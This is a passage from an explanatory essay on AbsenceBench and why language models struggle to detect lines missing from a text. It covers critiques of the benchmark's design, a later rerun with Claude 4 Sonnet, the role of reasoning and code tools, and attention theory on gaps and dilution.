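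Yorwba also sketched how a transformer might do the comparison. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and attention can average such lists:

1. Work out for each token whether it belongs to the original or to the copy.
2. Average all the tokens in the original, average all those in the copy, and subtract one average from the other.
3. Look for the tokens that most resemble the difference.

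The model finds missing lines by subtracting the copy from the original, and extra lines by subtracting the original from the copy. The procedure is otherwise the same. Yorwba concludes that a model that finds additions but not removals could in principle do both, and has probably not seen enough examples of removal in training.

Nobody has shown that models work this way. But following the sketch through gives a reason to be suspicious of the Harry Potter lines in particular. Let $s$ be the average of the lines that both texts share, $d$ the average of the lines that only the longer text has, and $f$ the share of the longer text that those lines make up. If all lines are about the same length, the longer text has the average $(1-f)s + fd$ and the shorter one has the average $s$. Subtracting gives

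$$f\,(d - s)$$

For lines deleted at random from a poem, $d$ and $s$ are both averages of lines from the same poem, so the difference between them will usually be small. For lines about Harry Potter in a Victorian ballad, $d$ is far from $s$, so the method would work much better, whether someone had inserted the lines or deleted them.

### How conspicuous were the inserted lines?

The prompts for the insertion test included the original text, but the models hardly needed to compare the two versions. A reader who had never seen the original poem could pick out the lines about Hogwarts from the altered copy.

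Fu and colleagues also told the models that the inserted lines related to Harry Potter, twice in the poetry prompt and once in the pull-request prompt. The deletion prompts contain no comparable hint, and one is hard to think of because the missing lines have nothing else in common. The insertion test is therefore close to an ordinary needle test with many needles, and the models' near-perfect scores on it are about what one would expect.

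The poetry scores also support this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored more than twice as high as the other two models at finding missing lines, but all three finished within 0.05 points of one another in the insertion test, which was too easy to show any difference between them. Insertion scores on the pull requests were a bit lower and more spread out, perhaps partly because the prompt mistakenly still ends by asking which lines from the original diff are missing in the new one. The literal answer is none, but the models evidently understood the intended question most of the time.

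The tasks also differ in where the lines to report appear, which is the first text in the deletion task and the second in the insertion task. A transformer processes text in order, and at each line it can use only that line and what came before. It can therefore compare an extra line in the copy with the whole original, but when it processes a line of the original that is missing from the copy, it has nothing yet to compare it with. This difference depends on the order in which Fu and colleagues present the texts, and swapping them would reverse it.

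So at least three things changed along with the direction of the edit: how well the lines fit their surroundings, whether the model had information about their topic, and which text contained them. The 57-point gap combines the effects of all these changes, and the data don't show how much each contributed. The topic of the lines probably accounts for some of the gap.

A fairer experiment needs no new documents. The tester takes the existing pairs from AbsenceBench and changes only the labels. The complete poem becomes a student's recitation with some lines too many, the cut poem becomes the original, and the model has to list the extra lines. These are exactly the lines that were missing before. Varying the order of the texts as well gives four conditions:

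| Question | Complete poem first | Cut poem first |
|---|---|---|
| Which lines are missing? | AbsenceBench as it stands | The recitation comes before the original |
| Which lines are extra? | The recitation comes before the original | The original comes before the recitation |

If models did equally badly in all four cases, the Harry Potter lines would explain most of the gap, and the difficulty would be in comparing two similar texts. If they did much better whenever the cut poem came first, the reading order would be responsible. Only a difference between the rows would show that models have trouble with omissions themselves, though that difference might also come from practice with one sort of question.

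A tester could just as easily run the opposite experiment by putting the Harry Potter lines into the original poem, leaving them out of the recitation, and telling the model that the missing lines are about Harry Potter. If GPT-4.1-mini then scored 99, a line's absence from the second text would not stop the model from finding it. Fu and colleagues ran neither experiment, so their claim that omissions are harder to find than insertions remains unproven for texts that a model can compare side by side.

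The evidence that models have trouble noticing what is missing is stronger when there is no original to compare with. Chen and colleagues gave a model lists of acceptable answers with planted errors, some with a wrong item added and others with a right one removed. They then subtracted how often the model made the same correction to a list that had no errors. Before the subtraction, a leading model caught additions only about one and a half times as often as removals. Afterward, its detection rate was 28 points above its false-alarm rate for added items but only 4 points above it for missing ones, a difference indistinguishable from zero. On lists built from WordNet, a database of related words, its detection rate for missing items was 26 points below its false-alarm rate, meaning it suggested additions to complete lists more often than it restored what was really missing.

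The planted items there were wrong answers in a list of right ones, so they didn't stand out by being off topic. The two tasks aren't exact opposites, however, because the model has to think of a missing item for itself, as with the salt in the bread recipe. One would therefore expect models to do better with additions, which does little to explain why they struggle when the missing line is visible in another text.

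### Error bars, prompts and people

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they calculated no error bars and ran no significance tests, because repeated runs would have cost too much. With roughly a thousand documents of each type, chance can't explain a gap of 57 points, but it could well explain the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores on the poems, which were 73.5 without reasoning and 72.7 with it.

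AbsenceBench tried only the two prompts and gave the models no worked examples, so it leaves open whether better instructions would help. This matters most for the pull requests, where a sentence telling the model to check each line against the second diff before listing it might remove many false reports and would be easy to try.

AbsenceBench also warns that its results may not carry over to legal or medical documents, longer texts, or images and sound, though it expects these to be harder. It's plausible that a hospital letter would be harder, because the wording changes. It's less obvious that comparing a contract with an earlier draft would be, since that is much the same task as the poems.

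AbsenceBench reports no human scores and doesn't list this as a limitation. It nevertheless concludes that models fail for completely different reasons than people do, and that the "shape" of a model's intelligence is unlike a human's. People with both versions and enough patience would surely find a short deletion easily, but a typical poetry item requires listing about 55 exact lines removed from a poem of 550, and a volunteer doing that by eye would miss some too. Without human results, nobody can tell whether a score of 73.5 is worse than a careful reader would manage, or whether people and models would overlook the same lines.

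## Replications, newer models, and the use of reasoning and tools

The AbsenceBench scores are from early 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since then. Only one published rerun appears to use a later model. Its results suggest that the poems and number sequences are nearly solved, but the pull requests are still difficult.

The rerun comes from *Croissant Tasks* (May 2026), which tested whether its file format describes a benchmark precisely enough for a coding agent (a model that writes and runs programs) to rebuild it from scratch. AbsenceBench was one of five test cases. One version used the prompts from Fu and colleagues' paper, and the other used more generic prompts based only on a description in the new format. The researchers monitored the agents' web access to prevent them from copying the original code.

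Both versions tested Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet on all 3,278 released documents. Here are its F1 scores next to the original ones for its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning:

| Documents | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original test | Claude 4 Sonnet, original prompts | Claude 4 Sonnet, generic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry | 73.5 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Numbers | 91.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Pull requests | 35.7 | 44.7 | 23.4 |
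| Average | 66.9 | 81.1 | 74.0 |

*Croissant Tasks* compares Claude 4 Sonnet's scores with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning scores. But the settings it lists for Claude 4 Sonnet don't mention reasoning, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores without reasoning are probably the fairer comparison. Anthropic has discontinued Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the rerun used a different model, so it isn't a strict replication and can't show whether the original scores were right.

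Anthropic released Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, a month before the AbsenceBench paper came out. If the rerun is right, a model that could nearly solve the poetry task already existed by then.

A poetry score of 98.6 means about one and a half mistakes in an average poem with 55 missing lines, so the model's lists would still contain a mistake fairly often. With the original prompts, the model got 63.3% of all documents exactly right. It got all 1,200 number sequences right and about 875 (42%) of the 2,078 poems and pull requests.

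### An earlier run scored far lower

These scores come from a second attempt. In the first full run, Claude 4 Sonnet's pooled F1 score was 71.3 with the original prompts and 58.6 with the generic ones. In the final run, on the same documents, the scores were 96.1 and 91.6.

The pooled scores are higher than the averages in the table because they combine the lines from all three types of document. The poems have roughly 65,000 missing lines and the pull requests about 3,300, so the pull requests barely affect the pooled scores. The averages of 81.1 and 74.0 are the right figures for comparing the rerun with the original paper.

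*Croissant Tasks* attributes the first run's low scores to "instruction-collapse failures" with long prompts, which presumably means that the model stopped following its instructions. In that run, 36.6% of the answers to the original prompts were perfect. The 1,200 number sequences make up the same share of the 3,278 prompts, so the model may have got every number sequence right and no poems or pull requests.

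For the final run, the researchers split the documents into chunks of 80. They checked automatically that the output for each chunk had the right number of rows in the right order, and reran some chunks.

It is unclear why splitting the run into chunks helped, since this doesn't shorten any prompt if the model sees one document at a time. The model could hardly have answered 80 poems at once, because the missing lines alone would come to about 37,000 tokens and the settings allowed 4,096. Perhaps a coding agent worked through each chunk and could use code to compare the texts. The listed settings count against this idea, because they describe an ordinary call to the model. Still, a perfect score on 1,200 number sequences is what one would expect from a program, so a run that explicitly rules out tools would be useful.

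The rerun supplies the error bars that the original paper lacked. The researchers drew 1,000 random samples from the saved answers and recalculated the scores for each. The 95% interval is 98.4 to 98.9 for poetry with the original prompts, and 41.8 to 47.4 for pull requests. These intervals cover only chance variation in which documents were in the test, not differences between runs, and here two runs of the same model on the same documents differed by 25 points or more.

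### Noticing a lost change and listing only that

On the pull requests, Claude 4 Sonnet over-reported with both prompts, but much more with the generic one:

| Per pull request, on average | Original prompt | Generic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Lines missing, according to the answer key | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Lines that the model listed | 13.1 | 26.1 |
| Recall | 99.9% | 92.6% |
| Precision | 28.8% | 13.4% |

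With the original prompt, the model overlooked only about three missing lines across all 887 pull requests. Listing many lines doesn't by itself explain this result. At a removal rate of one in ten, an average of 3.8 missing lines per pull request implies about 38 lines that could have been removed. Picking 13 of those at random would find only about a third of the missing ones.

So failing to notice a gap explains little of the low score. *Croissant Tasks* attributes the difference in scores between the prompts to their wording. The original prompt directs the model to the changed lines in each diff, while the generic prompt asks about omissions in general.

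But that difference shouldn't matter if Fu and colleagues removed only changed lines, as they report, because the right answer is then the same under either prompt and a model that lists an unchanged line is wrong.

Perhaps the model also quoted the lines around each gap to show where the missing text belonged. A narrower prompt would discourage this.

The answer key may also be incomplete. According to Hugging Face, which hosts the data, the longest original diff has about 56,600 characters and the longest cut one about 47,600. At least one diff must therefore have lost around 9,000 characters, yet the key never lists more than 19 missing lines. Those lines would have to average more than 450 characters, and most lines of code have fewer than 100.

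One odd diff is weak evidence, since diffs sometimes include data files with enormous lines. But if many of the cut diffs also lack lines that the key doesn't list, a model that correctly reported those lines would have nearly perfect recall and poor precision, which is what happened here. If some of those lines were unchanged, the generic prompt would do worse, which also happened. Unlisted missing lines would also help explain why strong and weak models scored so similarly on the pull requests in 2025.

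Anyone could settle this in a few minutes by comparing each pair of diffs with a short program and scoring its output against the answer key. A score near 100 would confirm that the models list lines that aren't missing, while a score near 45 would mean that the benchmark has been marking correct answers as wrong. Until someone publishes such a check, the pull-request scores are weak evidence that models can't detect absences.

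The data could also give a model's false-alarm rate, which F1 scores don't show. Some pull requests in the Hugging Face data have no missing lines, at least according to the answer key. The false-alarm rate would be how often a model reports missing lines in these.

### Scores for 2026 models

There seem to be no published AbsenceBench scores for the leading models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. The NeurIPS version of Fu and colleagues' AbsenceBench paper still gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 69.6 as its headline result.

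Current models are unlikely to do worse than Claude 4 Sonnet on the poems and numbers. With scores that close to 100, those two tasks probably can't separate good models any more, which may be one reason developers don't report them. The pull requests leave more room for improvement, but a better model won't necessarily score higher if the answer key is faulty.

### What reasoning adds

Fu and colleagues ran two models both with and without reasoning tokens. These are the changes in F1 score when the models could reason first:

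| Model | Poetry | Numbers | Pull requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +8.0 | +10.2 | +4.7 | +7.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.8 | +4.6 | +4.3 | +2.7 |

These modest gains took about 8,000 extra tokens per document, roughly three times the average document's length of 2,700 tokens. Of the reasoning models, Gemini generated the most reasoning tokens relative to document length, with 5.7 for every token of the original.

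Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were rewriting the document, perhaps several times. They infer this from how much text the models produced, but a model that kept rechecking a few doubtful lines would produce a similar amount.

Rewriting the original would still be a sensible approach, because a model that writes out each line and looks for it in the copy before moving on replaces one big comparison with hundreds of small searches. Writing out an average poem once takes about 4,700 tokens, so 8,000 isn't excessive for a long poem. Oddly, the models gained little from using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet should have scored far higher than 72.7 on the poems if it had carefully checked every line, so it either didn't do so or lost its place.

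The other reasoning models don't provide strong evidence that reasoning helps either. Four of the seven reasoning models scored below GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason, and DeepSeek-R1 only tied with Qwen2.5-72B, an open model that also doesn't reason. But these models differ in many other ways, so the two pairs in the table are better evidence.

If Claude 4 Sonnet really worked without tools, long reasoning isn't necessary for this task. It scored 98.6 with a limit of 4,096 output tokens, which is less than the length of an average poem, so it couldn't have written out a typical poem before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87.3 with long reasoning.

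### Letting the model run a program

Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could solve their tasks in linear time, meaning that the time it needs grows in proportion to the length of the document. Such a program could work like a person with one finger on each text:

1. Start at the first line of both the original and the copy.
2. If the two lines match, move down one line in both.
3. If they don't match, record the original's line as missing and move down only in the original.
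4. Carry on to the end of the original.

A poem of 550 lines takes 550 comparisons, and the list of missing lines is exactly right even if the poem has a refrain.

Any good coding model can write this program, so a model with a code tool should score close to 100 on AbsenceBench if the answer key is right. For a programmer worried about lost changes, this is the best way to use a model, and a sensible person would use comparison software too. A high score obtained this way shows that the model can recognise when a task needs an exact comparison, write the code and report the result, but not that it would notice a missing line while reading, because the program finds the line.

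AbsenceBench is useful even though a program can solve it. An ordinary text search could also solve the classic needle test by finding the sentence about a sandwich in Dolores Park. Both tests use simple tasks because the right answer is beyond dispute, and a failure still shows something about how well the model reads. It makes sense to report scores with and without tools separately.

Even with a tool, the model may have to copy both texts into its code if they are only in the prompt and not in files the program can open. This comes to about 9,000 tokens for an average poem, and any line the model drops or changes while copying can produce a wrong answer.

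The method also requires the copy to be exact apart from the deletions. If the student reciting the poem gets one word wrong, the simple program finds no match for that line and reports it and every later line as missing. Proper comparison software recovers from this, but it still can't distinguish a misremembered line from a forgotten one.

Comparing lines does not help find what is missing from a reworded text such as a doctor's note. Nobody can mark the gap for the reviewer either because, as Fox and colleagues observe, the gap's location is what the reviewer is trying to find.

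Fu and colleagues warn that solving their benchmark, AbsenceBench, isn't enough, and the warning applies to reasoning as well. They expect that regenerating the document, which can work for deleted lines, would probably fail for subtler omissions. That seems right, since copying out a bread recipe doesn't reveal that the salt is missing. Reasoning could still help if the model used it to work out what bread normally contains, but AbsenceBench can't test that.

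## Why a gap may be hard for a transformer to detect

Claude 4 Sonnet nearly solved the poem and number-sequence tasks that most models tested a few months earlier had failed. Any explanation for the earlier failures has to account for this improvement. Fu and colleagues attribute the failures to attention, because a deleted line has no key to attend to, and think fixing this may take architectures with very different mechanisms. They call this explanation an initial hypothesis and ran one experiment to test it.

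### Queries, keys and values

A transformer updates the list of numbers that represents each token, called a vector, layer by layer, and attention moves information between these vectors. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, compute three smaller vectors from each token's vector:

- The query describes the information the token needs.
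- The key describes the information the token has to offer.
- The value is what the token passes on if another token attends to it.

To update a token, the model multiplies its query $q$ with the key $k_j$ of each token $j$ it can see. The result is a score, which is high when query and key match. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

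$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. For all tokens at once, the same calculation is

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

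In a model that generates text, a token must not attend to later tokens, so the model sets their scores to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. Each layer has several attention heads (eight in the original transformer), which run this calculation in parallel with different queries and keys.

Suppose an attention head gives three tokens the scores 2, 0 and 0, which become weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If someone deletes the first token, the other two get 0.5 each. The weights still add up to 1, and no entry in the calculation stands for the deleted token. This is the problem Fu and colleagues have in mind.

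The deletion still changed the output, because the two remaining tokens now contribute almost five times as much as before. A later layer could in principle learn to detect the difference.

### Marking the gaps

Fu and colleagues tested their idea by giving attention something to land on. In place of each deleted line they put a placeholder, either the words `<missing line>` or a row of ten underlines. Three models took the test again, with these average F1 scores:

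| Model | No marker | `<missing line>` | Ten underlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 83.3 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 62.1 | 54.5 |

The paper's headline gain of 35.7% is a relative improvement, averaged across both markers. The average gain in points is 15.8. The two measures rank the models differently. With `<missing line>`, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1-mini gained almost the same number of points (16.4 and 16.6), but the relative improvement was 24.5% for Claude and 46.8% for GPT-4.1-mini, which started much lower.

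Claude's largest gain was on the pull requests, where the words raised its score from 35.7 to 64.9. The other two models both scored 46.8 on the pull requests with `<missing line>` and 36.5 with the underlines. These matching scores may be a copying mistake.

The gains are large, but a marker does more than supply a key. It also reveals where each line is missing and how many are gone, so the model no longer has to compare the two texts. It can do this instead:

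1. Read the line just before the marker.
2. Find that line in the original.
3. Copy out the line that follows it.

Marking the gaps makes the task close to a needle test, with the neighbouring line as the question. The model can also use the markers to know when to stop, which would help a good deal on the pull requests if the models were over-reporting there, as Claude 4 Sonnet later did. A person checking a recitation would also do better with the gaps marked, but that wouldn't show that human attention can't represent absences.

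Two results suggest that the missing key is only part of the problem. Both markers put tokens in the right place, but the words helped about five points more on average than the underlines, so part of the benefit may come from telling the model what the marker means. Even with the words, GPT-4.1-mini scored only 50.4 on the poems, compared with 99.5 when it had to list inserted lines about Harry Potter. The marker therefore closed less than a third of the difference between the model's scores on omitted and inserted lines. Fu and colleagues claim only that the lack of anything to attend to is at least one aspect of the problem. Fox and colleagues write that the markers confirmed the mechanism, which seems too strong.

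A fairer test would put the same marker between every pair of lines and tell the model that a line may or may not be missing there. Every gap would then have a key, but the markers would not show where lines were missing. If scores still rose, the hypothesis would be much more plausible.

I suspect they wouldn't rise much, because the copy already has a token at every gap.

AbsenceBench separates lines with a newline character, which the model reads as a token or part of one. After the first layer, each token's vector can carry information about neighbouring tokens. The vector for the first word after a gap can therefore encode that the word follows the wrong line, and later layers can attend to it.

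### How attention can respond to something absent

There is direct evidence that trained models use attention in this way. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. They broke the output of its attention heads into features, which are recurring patterns of activity, and looked for simple rules that predict when each feature is active. Some features follow what they call an absence rule, in which one word activates the feature unless a certain other word is also in the text.

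The mechanism is the same as in the three-token example. The second word has a higher attention score than the first, so when it is present it takes weight away from the first word, and its value pushes the feature down. When it is absent, the weight goes back to the first word and the feature becomes active. Friedman and colleagues found such rules in over a fourth of the features in the first layer. Their check was rough because it considered only the strongest pair of words for each feature. Suppressing a feature is also much simpler than listing missing lines.

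Attention can also signal that no relevant token was found. The attention weights must add up to 1 even when no token is relevant, and in practice they often go to the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a sink is unavoidable for some tasks. In the task studied, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a special trigger token, and zero everywhere else. Any single-layer model that does this almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on the first token wherever there is no trigger. In a model with several layers, at least one layer must do so at some position. The requirement disappears if the weights don't have to add up to 1.

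Ran-Milo points to an attention head in Google's Gemma 7B that behaves this way outside the laboratory task. It responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the token that marks the start of the text.

A head that searches the copy for a deleted line from the original could use the same default. Suppose, for illustration, that the head gives a score of 10 to a matching token, 5 to the first token and 0 to every other token. If the line is deleted and no token matches, the first token has the highest score.

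| Other tokens in the copy | Weight on the match, if the line is there | Weight on the first token, if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99% | 75% |
| 500 | 97% | 23% |
| 5,000 | 81% | 3% |

In a short text, the head clearly distinguishes the two cases. In a long one, it still finds a line that is present, but when the line is missing, its attention spreads over thousands of irrelevant tokens. A model could therefore do well on needle tests and badly on deletions at the same length. How widely the attention spreads depends on the scores, which a model learns in training. If the first token scored 8 instead of 5, it would get 86% of the weight when the line was missing from a 500-token text, and the match would still get 86% when the line was present.

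Comparing whole texts takes more than one such search, but theory suggests that transformers are well suited to it. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) studies string equality, the task of deciding whether two sequences are identical. It proves that a two-layer transformer can do this with a size that grows only with the logarithm of the sequences' length, whereas a one-layer transformer needs a size that grows in proportion to the length.

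A recurrent model, the main alternative to a transformer, reads one token at a time and keeps everything it remembers in a memory of fixed size. When it reads an original text and then a copy, it can compare the copy only with what it remembers of the original. If the memory is too small to hold the original, the model will also miss some differences. This counts against the suggestion that models need to move away from attention, at least toward recurrent models.

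String equality is easier than AbsenceBench because it needs only a yes-or-no answer and because a deletion shifts every later line out of position. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that ordinary training would find them.

### Listing what isn't in the input

Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, studied a task that consists entirely of noticing what is missing. They had board games in mind, where a player has to know which positions are still free. In their Set Complement Task, the input contains $s$ distinct tokens, in some order, from a set of $v$ possible tokens. The model must assign a probability of $1/(v-s)$ to each token that is not in the input and zero to each token that is.

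They solve it with a transformer that has one layer, one attention head and weights set by hand. All the attention scores are equal, so the head gives each of the $s$ input tokens a weight of $1/s$ and doesn't pick out any particular one. Each token's value lowers that token's own score as a possible output, so the tokens missing from the input have the highest scores.

In symbols, the output scores (called logits) for an input $t_1, \dots, t_s$ are

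$$f(t) = B_{t_s} + \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} D_{t_i}$$

where $D_{t_i}$ is what token $t_i$ contributes through attention, and $B_{t_s}$ is a small direct contribution from the last token. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

In an example with four possible tokens ($v = 4$), the input is (1, 2). The construction has a setting $C$ for how far apart the scores of absent and listed tokens should be. Each listed token lowers its own score by $v \times C$, which is 20 when $C = 5$.

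1. Token 1 contributes (−20, 0, 0, 0), and token 2 contributes (0, −20, 0, 0).
2. Attention averages the two, which gives (−10, −10, 0, 0).
3. Token 2 comes last, so its direct contribution of (0, −1, 0, 0) is added.
4. The logits are (−10, −11, 0, 0).

After the softmax, tokens 3 and 4 have 49.998% each, and tokens 1 and 2 share the remaining 0.003% or so. When token 4 is in the input, it raises the logits of the other three by 20 instead of lowering its own as they do. This gives the same differences between logits and saves one dimension.

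Tokens 3 and 4 have no keys here because they aren't in the input, yet the model still gives them nearly all the probability. So attention can compute an absence, provided the complete set is available to the model. In this task the weights encode that set, but in AbsenceBench it is the original document, which the model has to read from the prompt, so the result doesn't carry over directly.

The weak point is the factor $1/s$. As the input gets longer, each token makes up a smaller share of the average and pushes itself down less. Zsámboki and colleagues say that a model has precision $C$ if every absent token scores more than $C$ above every listed one and all absent tokens score the same. They prove the following for any one-layer model of this kind with equal attention weights. If it has precision $C$ on inputs of one and two tokens, and a single token never pushes itself down by $2C$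 or more relative to the others, then its precision on inputs of length $s$ is

$$\frac{2C}{s}$$

With $C = 5$, the guaranteed gap is 1 at ten tokens and 0.1 at a hundred. A gap of 1 makes an absent token 2.7 times as likely as a listed one, while a gap of 0.1 makes it only 1.1 times as likely, which is close to guessing. A model that always picked the top token would still be right every time, because the absent tokens score highest. But in a real model, small disturbances from other calculations could easily outweigh a difference of 0.1.

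Larger weights can make up for this. The hand-built model multiplies $C$ by the number of possible tokens, which keeps its gap above $C$ at every length. But with a thousand possible tokens, each token would have to lower its own score by 5,000.

The theorem also requires the model's vectors to have at least $v - 1$ entries. The original transformer had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens and vectors of 512 entries, so it could not have used this solution for its whole vocabulary. A larger model with many layers can use other solutions.

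To fix this, Zsámboki and colleagues propose normalising the output of attention, or rescaling it to a standard size. The averages (−10, −10, 0, 0) and (−1, −1, 0, 0) point in the same direction, so rescaling can recover most of what averaging removed. In their experiments with nine possible tokens, models with this step learned from three-token inputs and also worked on longer ones. The original transformer normalised its vectors after each attention step, but many later designs normalise before it because this makes training more stable.

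### Models start repeating items at around a hundred

*Attention Overflow* (Sileo, 2025) tested real language models on almost the same task. In one version, the model saw a shuffled list of whole numbers with one missing, such as 5, 7, 1, 3, 6, 8, 4, and had to name the missing one, here 2. The lists came from sets of 16 to 1,024 numbers. The missing number was never the smallest or largest, so the model could always tell the range. In the other version, the model saw a list of films a person had watched and had to suggest another.

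Sileo tested six models from mid-2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most of them named the missing number fairly reliably when the set had fewer than 128 numbers. Beyond 256, accuracy fell for all six, and they increasingly gave numbers already in the list. Sileo puts the start of the problem at around 100 items.

The models rarely named the film that had been held back, but this isn't a fair measure because many other films would have been good suggestions. Repeating a film from the list, however, is always wrong, and the models also did this more often as the lists grew. A user who listed more films to get better recommendations would have been more likely to get one they had already seen.

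The models did better when the question named the item. For lists of up to roughly a thousand numbers, Llama 3 8B could say whether a given number was in the list with about 75% accuracy or better, where guessing would give 50%. Sileo looked at the attention weights of another small model, Qwen3 4B, on this yes-or-no task. Attention concentrated on the number when it was in the list and spread across the list when it wasn't.

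This matches the invented scores above, and Sileo similarly concludes that checking a candidate against every item at once overloads attention as the list grows. But the spread-out pattern is visibly different from the focused one, so the model did contain a sign that the number was missing. The maps average over all heads in a layer, so they can't show whether any particular head used that sign.

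The prompt told models to answer directly, without explanation. A model that could reason first might have gone through the numbers one by one, and one with a code tool could have solved the task exactly, as Sileo suggests. So the limit of about 100 applies to direct answers from models that are now more than two years old.

More general theory also predicts this kind of dilution. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that if the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores is at most $\delta$, then with $n$ tokens no weight can exceed

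$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

They also show that $\delta$ has an upper limit in any transformer with a fixed vocabulary, so every head must spread its attention thinly in a long enough text. They trained a small model to find the largest of up to 16 items. Its attention was sharp with 16 items but blurred as they kept doubling the number.

The text length at which this limit matters depends on the attention head. On a file of about 4,000 tokens, the average $\delta$ in Gemma 2B was 5.69. A head with that value can put at most 6% of its attention on any one token in a text of 5,000 tokens, the average length of an AbsenceBench prompt. But the sharpest head had a $\delta$ of 14.78, and if it kept that value on longer texts, the limit would have no effect until the text passed two million tokens. So the theorem doesn't rule out a transformer finding individual lines in documents as short as those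 in AbsenceBench. Tasks that require averaging over the whole text, like the Set Complement Task, become difficult at much shorter lengths.

### Neurons that respond to missing objects

A study of models that take both images and text suggests that a model may detect that something is absent and still answer as if nothing were missing. In *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) made 600 pairs of images that differ in one element, such as a dog lying in a meadow and a dog lying on a bed, and asked yes-or-no questions about the images. The open model LLaVA-v1.5 answered 95.2% of the questions correctly when the right answer was "yes", but only 48.0% when the question mentioned something that wasn't in the picture and the right answer was "no".

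The model correctly answered 88.6% of open questions, such as what the dog was lying on. It often recognized the meadow but still agreed that there was a bed, so image recognition wasn't the main problem.

Kim, Ryu and colleagues then looked inside the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after attention has gathered information for it. For each neuron there, they compared its activity on words that matched the image with its activity on words that didn't. Some neurons behaved very differently in the two cases, whatever the word was. They took the 900 neurons with the clearest difference, about a quarter of one percent of the total, and changed their activity:

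| Change | Accuracy when the answer is "no" |
|---|---|
| None | 48.0% |
| Switch off the 900 neurons | 41.5% |
| Switch off 900 random neurons | 48.5% |
| Double the activity of the 900 neurons | 50.5% |
| Double the activity of 900 random neurons | 47.7% |

The neurons evidently help the model detect that something is missing, though the effects are small. But when a simple classifier trained on the activity of such neurons overrode the model's answers, accuracy on the "no" questions rose from 48.0% to 77.5%. Accuracy on the "yes" questions fell from 95.2% to 89.5%, so some of the gain came from saying "no" more often, but overall accuracy still rose from 71.6% to 83.5%. The model therefore had much better information about absences than its answers reflected.

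The benefit varied between models. Gemma 3, a newer one, already got 86.7% of the "no" questions right, and the classifier didn't improve on that. The questions also name the absent thing, as OneRULER's "none" questions do, so the neurons aren't evidence that a model would notice an absence without being asked about it. Nobody seems to have looked for similar neurons that respond to lines missing from a text.

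### An architectural limit, dilution or too little practice

These findings leave three main explanations for the low AbsenceBench scores. They aren't mutually exclusive, but they make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Attention can't represent a gap | Every transformer does badly without markers or tools, even on short texts and after training |
| The signal gets weaker with length | The same model does well on short texts and gradually worse on longer ones |
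| Models have had too little practice | A newer transformer can do much better at the same length, but the skill may not carry over to other formats |

The architectural explanation has the least support. The Set Complement construction shows that attention can compute an absence, and Claude 4 Sonnet, presumably also a transformer, later came close to a perfect score on the poems and number sequences. The main evidence for the explanation was the markers, which revealed the location of every gap. It is still plausible that absences are harder for transformers to learn than things that are present, which is a weaker claim.

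Dilution fits the pattern within each model much better. Length explained over half of the variation in scores between poems, and models in Sileo's study got worse as the lists grew. Dilution also explains why a model can check one named number more easily than it can produce a missing one. But it can't be the only cause, because Claude 4 Sonnet was tested on poems just as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. At those lengths, a better-trained model seems able to overcome dilution.

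Lack of practice is the best explanation for the improvement between models. It also fits the image study, where the information was there but the model hadn't learned to act on it. But the evidence is indirect. Anthropic may have trained Claude 4 Sonnet on similar tasks, or the model may be better in general. The rerun also leaves some doubt about whether the model worked without tools.

Sileo trained Llama 3 8B on 500 number lists with fewer than 256 items. The model got better at similar lists, but not at longer lists or lists of films. Sileo thinks this may be a sign of a limit in the architecture that more data may not fix. But it could also mean that the model learned only a narrow skill from so few examples.

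Too little practice probably explains most of the low scores in early 2025, and dilution probably explains why scores fell as documents got longer. A larger training experiment could test this by taking an open model that did badly, such as Llama 4 Maverick, training it on many thousands of poems with missing lines, and testing it on new poems of the same length, much longer poems, and contracts. If attention can't represent gaps, the model would hardly improve on any of them. If lack of practice was the problem, it would improve a lot on poems of the same length, and if dilution also matters, it would do worse on the longer ones. Results on the contracts would show whether it had learned to compare texts in general.

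Such an experiment would still cover only surface omissions. Sharper attention would help less with semantic omissions. Fox and colleagues point out that a judge that looks for evidence has nothing to cite in those cases.

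## Language models asked to find omissions in clinical notes

AI scribes draft a doctor's note from a recording of the consultation. Clinics need a way to check these notes, and a cheap one is an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and reports problems. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues published the most thorough test so far of whether such judges notice omissions.

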